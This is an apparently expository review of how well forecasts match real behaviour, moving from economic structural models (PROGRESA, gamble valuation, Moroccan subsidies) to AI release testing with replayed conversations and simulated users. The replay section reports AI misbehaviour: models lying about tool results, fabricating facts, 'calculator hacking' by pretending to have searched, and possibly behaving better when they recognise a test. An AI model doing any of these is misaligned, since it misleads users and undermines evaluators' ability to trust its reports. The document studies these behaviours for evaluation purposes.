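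Todd and Wolpin favour testing a model on data held back from the fitting, because economists usually keep adjusting a model until it fits, and quite different models can end up fitting the same data equally well. Researchers can't adjust a model to fit the held-back data. David Wise was the first to use this approach with a randomised experiment, in 1985. He fitted a model of housing demand to families without a rent subsidy and used it to forecast the behaviour of families who had one. As far as Todd and Wolpin know, nobody else tried the approach until they did, about two decades later.

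Economists had already tested forecasts without randomisation. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden and colleagues forecast how many people would use BART, the San Francisco area's rapid transit system, before it opened, and later checked the forecast against actual demand. BART was a new option, as an untried feed would be. But a before-and-after comparison is harder to interpret than a randomised trial, because fuel prices or jobs may change in the meantime.

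*Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) describes two other early tests. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise used data from before 1982 to forecast how many older workers at one firm would leave when it offered them a bonus to retire. Their structural model, in which workers look ahead, forecast this more accurately than a reduced-form model. Keane and Wolpin forecast which occupations young men would hold later in life, and their structural model was more accurate for white-collar work but less accurate than the reduced-form model for blue-collar work.

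### School subsidies in Mexico

Todd and Wolpin's own test used the Mexican school payments programme, PROGRESA, which required children to attend at least 85% of school days. The government picked 320 of 506 villages at random to receive payments and kept the other 186 as controls. The payments ranged from 630 pesos a year for a child in third grade to 2,295 for a girl in ninth grade. Together with some smaller aid, they came to about a quarter of an average family's income.

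In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child should go to school, work for pay or help at home. Todd and Wolpin fitted it to families in the control villages and to families in the treatment villages before the payments began, so none of them had received the subsidy. Differences in what children could earn again served as a proxy for the subsidy.

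They published the final results in 2006. Chen (2018), in *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*, reproduces them alongside attendance in the control villages in the same year:

| Children | Attendance with the subsidy | Structural forecast | Attendance in control villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 6–11 | 98.5% | 97.1% | 96.5% |
| Boys 6–11 | 98.7% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
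| Girls 12–15 | 74.4% | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| Boys 12–15 | 76.3% | 77.1% | 72.5% |
| Girls 12–15, behind in school | 71.4% | 72.3% | 58.7% |
| Boys 12–15, behind in school | 71.6% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Girls 13–15, behind, finished primary | 51.5% | 58.7% | 44.4% |
| Boys 13–15, behind, finished primary | 58.3% | 66.7% | 57.1% |

Six of the eight forecasts are within 2 percentage points, and the other two are off by 7.2 and 8.4. The average error is 2.8 points. Assuming that the subsidy would have no effect, and so using the control villages' attendance as the forecast, gives an average error of 5.1 points. The theory therefore helped overall, but it did no better than the no-effect forecast for the last group of girls and much worse for the last group of boys.

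The model predicted the subsidy's effect less well than it predicted attendance under the subsidy. For girls aged 12 to 15, it predicted attendance 13.1 points higher in the treatment villages than in the control villages, but the real gap was 7.9 points. The predicted gap was too large in all six groups of older children. In most of them, the model got attendance with the subsidy about right but underestimated attendance without it. The samples are small, with about 200 girls aged 12 to 15 in each set of villages, so the discrepancy could be due to chance. But a company that wants to know how much a new feed will change people needs an accurate estimate of the gap, and an accurate forecast of behaviour under the new feed doesn't guarantee one.

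The test also assumes that control families didn't expect to join the programme later, since families who did might have kept their children in school in preparation. Todd and Wolpin looked for signs of this and found that the model fitted behaviour about equally well in 1997, before the programme began, and in 1998. A study by Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago found mixed evidence on whether control families expected to join.

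### Machine learning on the same families

Chen gave the same forecasting task to five machine-learning models. Two of them, CART and C4.5, are single decision trees, which sort children into groups using a series of questions, such as whether a child is over 12 or behind in school, and predict the usual outcome for each group. Random forest and AdaBoost combine many trees, and LASSO is a regression that drops weak predictors.

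Chen used the same kind of data as Todd and Wolpin, with no subsidised households. Including families who already received the subsidy would have made the test much easier. The data did include the treatment villages a year earlier, so it covered many of the same families. A company forecasting the behaviour of its existing users has the same advantage.

All five models had smaller average errors than the structural model, from 2.15 points for AdaBoost to 2.54 for C4.5. Their largest error was 6.7 points, compared with 8.4 for the structural model. They were more accurate on the two hardest groups but mostly less accurate on the four in the middle. Chen concludes that Lucas's critique may not matter much in practice for this kind of policy.

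That conclusion is too strong. The hardest groups in Chen's data contain only 84 girls and 123 boys, so their attendance rates have a standard error of about 5 points, and differences of a point or two between models mean little. Two of the five models also didn't account for the subsidy. CART didn't use household income, through which the subsidy would have entered, so it would have made the same forecast for the same children if the government had paid nothing. Chen reports that C4.5 didn't capture the programme's effect either.

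These trees still beat the structural model because Chen scored the models on attendance, not on the change in attendance. CART overestimated attendance even without a subsidy, by 6.4 points for girls aged 12 to 15 in the 1998 control group, which helped offset the subsidy effect it missed. Girls of that age had also attended slightly more in the treatment villages than in the control villages before the payments started. The result shows that a flexible model can predict attendance well in the year after a policy change, but it is weak evidence that such a model can predict the policy's effect.

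Chen also had each model simulate families from the year of marriage onwards, predicting income, pregnancies, attendance and failed grades one year at a time. For the 1997 control group, the structural model's largest error was 7.9 percentage points. The machine-learning models' largest errors ranged from 12.8 points for C4.5 to 38.7 for CART, which predicted that 22% of the hardest group of boys to predict would be in school when 61% were. The simulation involved no subsidy, and the models had been fitted to these same families, so it tests whether errors build up over time.

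Chen blames inaccurate predictions of income, pregnancy and school failure. Income can't be the whole explanation, because the random forest that simulated income had a smaller average error on the training data than the structural model (4,721 pesos against 7,121). Another possible reason is that Chen chained four separately fitted models, whereas the structural model treats births and schooling as connected decisions by one household. A learned user model that simulates months of use faces the same problem.

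### Predicting how people value gambles

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader comparison, using 44 samples of people from 14 experimental papers. Each person had looked at gambles with two possible prizes and named the certain sum they considered equally good. The researchers fitted models to one sample and used them to predict the sums people named in another.

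The two theories were expected utility and cumulative prospect theory. In the first, people weight the value of each prize by its probability, and one number describes how much they dislike risk. The second has four numbers, and people can also misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. The flexible models were a random forest and kernel regression, which gives the most weight to similar past cases.

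When Andrews and colleagues fitted the models to some observations from a sample of people and tested them on other observations from the same sample, both flexible models predicted more accurately than both theories in 38 of the 44 samples. The margin was small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times that of the random forest.

The ranking of the models reversed when they were tested on a new sample. Each model's score was its error on the new sample divided by the smallest error that any of the models achieved when fitted to that sample, which allows comparison between samples that differ in difficulty. A score of 1 means that a model fitted to other people predicted as well as the best model fitted to the new sample. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The forest sometimes carried over just as well,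 but its worst scores were much worse. Tuning the flexible models to predict better within a sample made them predict worse in other samples.

The researchers illustrate the difference with an example. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3, and this is the only gamble in the data. Expected utility and a decision tree can both fit it perfectly. A new gamble then pays $20 with probability 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility predicts just under $11. The tree predicts $3, which is less than the smallest prize, because $3 is the only value in its data.

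The real data fit this account. In three of the samples, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the models were fitted to one of these samples, the random forest's error was typically about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times when they were fitted to other samples. But the theories' advantage disappeared across 30 samples from different countries that used nearly identical gambles. People in different countries valued the same gamble differently, and the theories predicted those differences no better than the flexible models did.

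So theory helped with unfamiliar situations but not with different responses to familiar ones. Neither theory of gambling included anything to explain why people in one country are more cautious than people in another. For a feed, this suggests that a good theory could help when the new policy shows combinations of person and clip that were rare in the log. It would help with a change in how people respond to a familiar clip only if it included the cause of the change, such as the belief *d* in the example of Tom and Ines.

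Andrews and colleagues note that their basic method doesn't cover forecasts of a policy change, because data from before and after the change are unlikely to be interchangeable. The method would work with a record of many past changes, each with a forecast and an outcome. If a company had such records for 19 releases, its next forecast would have about a 1 in 20 chance of missing by more than any previous one. This holds only if the next release is no more unusual than the others, and a shift from flattery to candour probably would be more unusual.

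### Choosing whom to pay in Morocco

Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, judged forecasts by the decisions they led to. They imagined that Morocco wanted to pay families to enrol their children in primary school but had no trial of its own, only the results of the Mexican trial and data on unsubsidised Moroccan families. They used each method to choose which children to pay for, then used a real Moroccan trial to estimate how much those choices would have raised enrolment, net of the cost.

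They compared four methods:

- a simple table of the subsidy's effect in Mexico by age and sex
- a type of random forest that also used many other facts about the child and household
- the comparison that treats a subsidised child as one with more family income and lower possible earnings, applied to Moroccan data
- a structural model with forward-looking families, based on work by Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago

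The simple table and the forward-looking structural model did best, although they selected quite different children. The table selected only 13% of children for payment, because nearly all the younger ones would have enrolled anyway. Compared with paying for everyone, this lowered enrolment by 3.5 percentage points but improved the result net of costs by 6.5 points. The random forest selected more children and raised enrolment by another point, which wasn't worth the extra cost. Gechter and colleagues suspect it had fitted quirks of the Mexican programme.

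The other structural method overstated the subsidy's effect and did only slightly better than paying the subsidy for everyone. It used theory to translate the subsidy into income and earnings, but relied on the data to estimate how enrolment depended on them, and the researchers think this part was too flexible. In this case simplicity mattered at least as much as theory. The findings are preliminary and cover only one pair of countries.

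Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, cites this work as evidence that structural models are better than black-box methods for recommending policies in new places. The 2019 results are less clear, because one structural model did poorly and a table of averages was among the best performers. Liang also says more empirical work is needed to establish how widely the advantage of economic models holds.

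Published tests may make models built on theory look better than they are. A researcher whose model predicts badly can revise it and try again, or drop the project. Suppose 20 teams each have a one-in-five chance of making a close forecast by luck alone. About four will succeed, and if only those four publish, every published test will be a success. It is hard to know how common this is. When researchers test a model on data held back from a finished trial, the results also exist while they are building the model, so readers have to trust that the researchers didn't use them.

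### What a theory would add for a feed

Subsidies are a favourable case for theory because families know the rule and the amount, and the payment works much like a change in children's wages. Gambles are simpler still, because the experimenter states the odds. Users have to guess how a new feed works, and it mainly changes what follows a click. Structural models are worst at forecasting the effects of that kind of change. Researchers also haven't tested any theory of clicking as thoroughly as the theories of gambling.

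In the earlier example of a feed with two clips, people click less on B as it fills more of the feed. Suppose B's share varied between 10% and 20% in past weeks, and people clicked on it 30% of the time at the lower share and 28% at the higher. The company wants to raise the share to 80%, where the true click rate would be 15%.

| Model | Forecast of B's click rate at an 80% share |
|---|---|
| Decision tree, which repeats the nearest result | 28% |
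| Each extra 10 points of share costs 2 points of clicks | 16% |
| Each extra 10 points of share costs a fifteenth of the remaining clicks | 18.5% |

Both theories of boredom give much more accurate predictions than the tree. But all three models fit the old weeks equally well, and the tree's prediction would have been right if people had stopped getting more bored once B passed 20%. The company needs other evidence to choose between the models, such as experiments on repetition or data from an earlier feed that showed mostly one kind of clip.

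Responses to the candid assistant are harder to predict because several theories apply at once. People may treat its criticism as information about their plans, as an insult, or as a sign that the company has made the product worse. Each theory would give a different prediction from the few objections in the old log.

### Combining theory with flexible models

Engineers can build theory into a flexible model. Liang describes a study by Plonsky and colleagues, who trained algorithms to predict which of two gambles people would pick. Adding simple summaries, such as the difference in average payoff, reduced the squared error by more than 70%. Adding features that psychologists considered important, including measures of regret, reduced the remaining error by 37%. A feed's engineers could give their model a measure of how often a person has recently seen each subject, instead of relying on it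 to learn this from raw history.

Theory can also set the form of the model while a neural network estimates its parameters. A company could keep the formula *a* + *kd* for clicks and let a network predict each person's *a* and *k* from their history. Liang says designs like this remain useful in new situations, as structural models do, while allowing for complicated differences between people. The network would still need data from more than one value of *d*.

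*Teaching Economics to the Machines* takes a third approach, training a neural network first on artificial data generated by a structural model and then on real data. The network starts with the theory's predictions and can depart from them where they don't fit the real data. In a test on financial option prices, it substantially outperformed both the theory alone and a network trained only on real data. Pricing options is very different from predicting responses to a new policy, but a company could try the same method with a theory of how users respond.

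Language models differ from other flexible models because they have learned from a vast amount of writing by and about people. The economist John Horton proposed using them as stand-ins for experimental subjects, and compared this to Lucas's description of theories as artificial economies in which to try out expensive policies. Liang argues that a theory's assumptions constrain what it predicts in a new situation, whereas a language model's answers in one task need not be consistent with its answers in another. Liang therefore sees no reason to assume that a language model's predictions will generalise, though the model may have learned something about people that keeps its answers consistent.

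The studies Liang reviews found that language models reproduce many human tendencies. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Simulated players, like real ones, nearly always accepted offers of half or more and hardly ever accepted less than a tenth. But the models were more generous than the median person in such games, and their answers varied much less than people's. When researchers used models to simulate people answering ten general-knowledge questions, most of one model's simulated people got all ten right.

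Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far more capable. That doesn't necessarily make them better at imitating people, since greater knowledge may make ordinary mistakes harder to reproduce. A fair test needs an outcome that nobody has written about yet. Old trials are a poor test because a language model could simply repeat the published results. Economists have been publishing results from PROGRESA, for example, for more than twenty years, and a model's training data probably include them.

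## Do forecasts from old conversations and simulated users match real use

Each release of an AI system provides a test of the forecasts made for it. Developers now make these forecasts by replaying old conversations with the new model, or by having it talk to a language model that plays the user. Several groups have recently compared these forecasts with what happened when real people used the systems.

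### Replaying conversations before a release

Williams and colleagues tested replay on GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. A grading model checked each final reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned.

To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, the team took conversations that people had started with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. They later counted misbehaviour the same way in real conversations from GPT-5.4's second and third weeks in use. They fixed the final forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had seen those results. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

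| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. In "calculator hacking", the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behaviour was the worst of the 20, too low by a factor of 21.

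Across 60 forecasts for three of the models, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so even a simple forecast can correlate highly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and result, and using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives 0.87.

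Replay predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on the kinds of disallowed content that both covered. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and the usual tests did so in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, including the smaller changes, replay was right in 20 and the usual tests in 16.

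Even so, replay did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. Replay was better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. A company can't tell beforehand which kind of case it faces, and a large predicted change isn't a reliable sign. Replay predicted that calculator hacking would fall to about a sixth of its old rate, but the rate tripled.

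Even if replay gets the rates wrong, it can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Replayed conversations are also harder for models to recognise as tests, which matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real ones and a similar share of replayed ones.

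### Where the errors came from

A replay forecast can be wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the test setup differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by having GPT-5.4 also replay conversations that people had started with GPT-5.4 itself. Let F be the forecast rate from GPT-5.2's conversations, R the rate from replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations, and A the actual rate in use. Then

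F/A = (F/R) × (R/A).

The ratio F/R compares a model's results on old and new conversations in the same test setup, so it measures the effect of using old conversations. R/A compares the test setup with the real product on conversations from the same period. The two errors can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't mean both are small.

The test setup caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the product perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the setup must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed.

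The setup is harder to get right for AI agents that edit files and run programs, because each action depends on the state of a computer system that has since changed. Running an unreleased agent on the live system could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions from its own staff. A model shown a real and a simulated session, and asked to pick the real one, chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra records to use. When the simulator could use the original session, a copy of the code and other records, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

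The age of the conversations affected forecast accuracy, though less than the setup did. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more about 64% of the time. That is better than chance and useful to outside researchers without access to a company's logs, but it is a weak basis for a release decision.

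For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate also varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may be due to changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions. It still suggests that a company should replay its most recent conversations, and Williams and colleagues now think this would have been better than using the longer period they chose.

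### Replay stops before the person answers

Only the ratio F/R in these results reflects a change in people. It was within a factor of about 2.5 of 1 for all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, so GPT-5.4 behaved fairly similarly whether the conversation had started with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. This is encouraging for a company that wants to forecast how its model will behave.

Replay leaves out the person's response, so its results are not evidence that the company can forecast the model's influence. A change in people affects the ratio F/R only if it also affects the model's misbehaviour. If GPT-5.4's users had started following its advice twice as often, for example, the rate of hateful content would probably have stayed the same.

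Williams and colleagues mention that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments. That supports keeping replay simple when forecasting misbehaviour, but the experiments didn't score forecasts of people's responses, so the result doesn't support doing the same for those.

The models were also similar. All belonged to the GPT-5 series, each replaced its predecessor within a few months, and the GPT-5.4 results came from its first three weeks, when people had little time to adjust. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence that replay would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. A switch from a flattering assistant to a candid one might change people's conversations much more than the switch from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 did.

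Replay predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, the category closest to influence, but the rate rose to about 2.5 times its old level. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3, which is more than old conversations alone can explain, so the test setup must have caused at least part of the error. The rest could come from people having different conversations with the new model.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

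A user simulator stands in for people when a developer forecasts what they will do next. It is usually a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a person with a certain goal. Some developers instead train a model on the human side of logged conversations, creating a learned user model that produces text rather than clicks.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares real people with simulated users on τ-bench, which tests how well an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. The test normally uses simulated customers. In this study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customers in its 165 tasks, all with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users.

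The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person gave a name and postcode in a fragment, had to give details again after an authentication error, and didn't know which order it was. The exchange took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three turns. The language models also rated the agent higher than people did for seeming human and for being worth using again.

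Zhou and colleagues tried to make one simulator more realistic by telling it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration when things went wrong. It became less polite, as they intended, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did and showed less emotion than before. Its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The best of the 31 simulators scored 76.0, and separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people, except within the GPT family.

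Some simulators made the agent look too good, but with four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people, the agent succeeded less often than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

Customer service involves a narrow range of requests, and the people in that study were acting. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with people who used a chatbot for their own reasons. The researchers took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, worked out what each person wanted, and gave the simulators the same goals. A language model then described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests and reacted to answers.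 The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them.

On a measure where 0 means no difference, two sets of real users differed by 0.03 for coding and 0.02 for writing. The closest simulators differed from real users by 0.25 for coding and 0.41 for writing. The writing figure may understate the gap, because that simulator's training data overlapped with the test conversations. In the coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at rejecting a proposed solution or asking for another, but it rarely imitated the terse, commanding users in the log. It also produced many greetings and thanks, which real users seldom gave. Using two simulators that behaved differently sometimes narrowed the gap a little, but it remained large.

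### Matching the log is not the same as forecasting

These studies test whether simulated users resemble real ones, not whether simulated users respond to a new assistant as real people would. Zhou and colleagues had people talk to only one agent. When they later tried five of the simulators with a different agent, the simulators ranked in largely the same order for realism. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show how people would have behaved with the second agent.

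In the comparison with WildChat, the real people had talked to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, while the simulated users talked to a much newer model, Qwen3.5. Real people might have behaved differently with Qwen3.5, just as people who got a better image generator wrote longer prompts. A simulator that correctly anticipated this change would have looked less realistic in the comparison. Both sets of real users had used the old models, so the small difference between them doesn't help to separate the effect of the newer assistant from simulator error.

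Suppose 30% of people correct an old assistant at least once in a conversation, but only 10% would correct a better one. A simulator in which 30% of users correct the new assistant would match the old assistant's logs but predict three times the true rate, while an accurate simulator would look unrealistic compared with those logs.

Most of the measured gap probably comes from flaws in the simulators. Zhou and colleagues found the same excessive politeness in simulators when they and people talked to the same agent, so it can't be a reaction to a newer assistant. But as simulators improve and the obvious differences disappear, further tuning them to match old logs may start to make their forecasts worse.

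### Tests in which the assistant changed

A better test has both people and simulated users talk to at least two assistants, then checks whether the difference between the assistants is the same for both groups. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the user simulator. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on what people had written in WildChat.

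Then 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks such as blog posts and personal statements. At every turn, each person saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the original 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the original 58% of the time, and to the role-play version 57% of the time.

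The researchers also had each assistant talk to each simulator, with other language models scoring the conversations out of 100:

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the WildChat simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the WildChat simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 |

A company that relied on the role-playing simulator would have expected a 20-point improvement from an assistant that people liked no better than the original, and would have judged the two trained assistants equally good when people preferred one of them. The WildChat simulator did show a difference between the two, but it still predicted a 12-point gain for the role-play version. The simulators may not be the only source of error, because the language models that did the scoring could have given scores that were too high,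 and the simulated conversations covered a wider range of tasks than the human study did.

The result is good evidence for training simulators on what people actually wrote. A larger WildChat simulator produced better assistants, but a larger role-playing model did not. Suh and colleagues caution that the simulator must stay realistic as the assistant changes during training. This is the overlap problem again, since training an assistant to be more candid would move its conversations steadily further from those in a flattering assistant's log. Their study also measured only which reply people preferred at the time, not whether the assistants changed what people did or believed afterwards.

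Other researchers have tested simulated responses to changes in headlines and websites. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) used an archive of experiments by the website Upworthy and found that a language model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on real people. The shopping simulators described earlier also varied widely in how much of a real effect they reproduced. By contrast, *SimGym* (2026) sent simulated shoppers, modelled on a shop's real customers, to two versions of the shop's website and reports that they reliably predicted the outcomes of live tests.

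Persson also shows that researchers can correct the language model's answers with data from real people, which closed the gap in the Upworthy experiments. The correction works only if the model's answers capture everything about the change that affects people, and if those answers relate to people's behaviour in the same way in the new setting as in the correction data. A company with a candid assistant would need data on how people respond to candour, which its log lacks. Persson adds that long-term outcomes make the problem harder.

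The choice of outcome also matters. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) makes the right kind of comparison, between a ranking of agents based on simulated users' reactions and one based on real users' reactions. Its score adds a point when a user accepts the agent's work and subtracts one when they correct or reject it. But it also adds a point when the session ends, so a candid assistant would gain a point when a user gives up on it and leaves.

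### A bank's customer service agent

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated customers on four versions of a chatbot that the Brazilian bank Nubank had released to answer questions about card deliveries. For each version, the study compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones, using an automatic grader to check for five kinds of failure.

The simulation identified the best and worst of the four versions but put the middle two in the wrong order. The correlation between simulated and real failure scores was 0.74. The simulation ordered five of the six pairs of versions correctly, but a random ordering would do at least that well one time in six, so this is weak evidence. A simpler simulator that prompted a language model directly did much worse and ranked the best version last.

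The simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones. The customer wrote no more than 50 words in total in 89% of real conversations, compared with 22% of simulated ones. The grader scored what the agent did, so the comparison, like replay, doesn't show whether customers reacted to each version as the simulation predicted.

Nubank then used simulation to choose among five versions of a successor that handles a wider range of card problems. The chosen version passed customers to human staff unnecessarily in 16.0% of simulated conversations, compared with 22.4% for the first version. In a live test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for human support was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the old card-delivery agent. Customers' willingness to recommend the service, measured as the percentage who would minus the percentage who wouldn't, was 36.7 points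 higher.

Those improvements are large, but they don't confirm the forecast, because the simulation had compared the chosen version with other versions of the new agent, while the live test compared it with the old agent. In a later live test, a different language model that had done well in simulation raised the share of sessions without human support by another 8.8 points and left satisfaction about the same. Neither test included a version that the simulation had rejected, so the bank can't tell whether it rejected a better one. Two of the study's authors work for the company that makes the simulator.

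### The right order at the wrong level

Alcobaça and colleagues reply that a simulator only has to reveal differences large enough to affect a decision, even if it doesn't reproduce real failure rates, and that a live test can settle the rest. For example, the best agent may still rank first when simulated customers are too patient with every agent.

Search engines provide some of the best evidence for this defence. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, had a simulated user rate 12 search systems and compared the resulting ranking with one based on human judgements. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.66 on one year's data and 0.91 on each of the next two years'. *SimEval-IR* (2026) found values of at least 0.77 for every simulator that took account of whether the results were relevant.

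Zerhoudi and colleagues found that their simulator ranked search engines just as well when they removed the description of the person it was playing, because the ranking depended on its ability to judge whether a passage answered the question. In *SimEval-IR*, simulators that behaved more realistically were only moderately better at ranking systems. A simulator that ranks search engines well can therefore still be bad at predicting how people will use them.

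The evidence for chatbots is also fairly encouraging. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared ratings of assistants by simulated and real users, and concluded that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, its best simulators correlated at about 0.70 with people's judgements. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated and human rankings in 1,855 trials. The simulators recovered people's broad preferences between models, but predicted an individual's ranking less well than that person's own ratings did. This weakness matters if a company worries about a small group of vulnerable users whose reactions differ from the average.

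*EIBench* (2026) tested how well models handle people's emotions, which is closer to the family quarrels that people bring to an assistant. Rankings from two simulators correlated with people's ranking at 0.82 and 0.70. But each simulator favoured its own model, and the two models that people liked best were in the middle of both simulators' rankings. Sampled conversations suggested that how a model positioned itself, for example by saying "let's figure this out together", affected people's judgements more than the simulators'. A flattering assistant and a candid one differ mostly in this kind of positioning.

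A correct ranking of candidates is also not enough to decide whether any of them is good enough to release. Zerhoudi and colleagues scored search results on a scale from 0 to 1. On one set of hard questions, results from real users' queries scored 0.02, while results from a simulator with a standard prompt scored 0.15. A company willing to release anything above 0.05 would have made the wrong decision if it had relied on the simulator. When a real user's query found nothing relevant, the simulator's query still found something 57% of the time.

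The company couldn't have fixed this by subtracting a constant, because the same simulator was almost unbiased on an easier set of questions. Telling the simulator to write short queries, as real people do, reduced the error on the hard questions but didn't remove it. Training a model on real queries lowered the score to 0.03, close enough to the real figure that the difference could be chance. Neither a classifier nor human judges could tell that model's messages from real ones. But the researchers compared it with messages people had already written, and didn't test how people would change their searches if the system changed.

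An influence estimate is a difference between two policies, so an error that is the same for both cancels out. But if the simulator's error depends on the policy, the estimate can get the size of the difference wrong or rank the policies in the wrong order. In an invented example, one customer service agent asks for missing details and another guesses them. With real people, the agent that asks succeeds 70% of the time and the one that guesses 55%. Simulated customers who volunteer every detail at the start would prevent most of the guessing agent's mistakes, so the success rates might rise to 75% and 80%, putting the worse agent first.

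The same error could arise with the assistants in the running example. If simulated users gave in whenever the assistant objected, the candid version would look much more persuasive than it is, because it objects to one plan in three. The results for the flattering version would hardly change, since it almost never objects.
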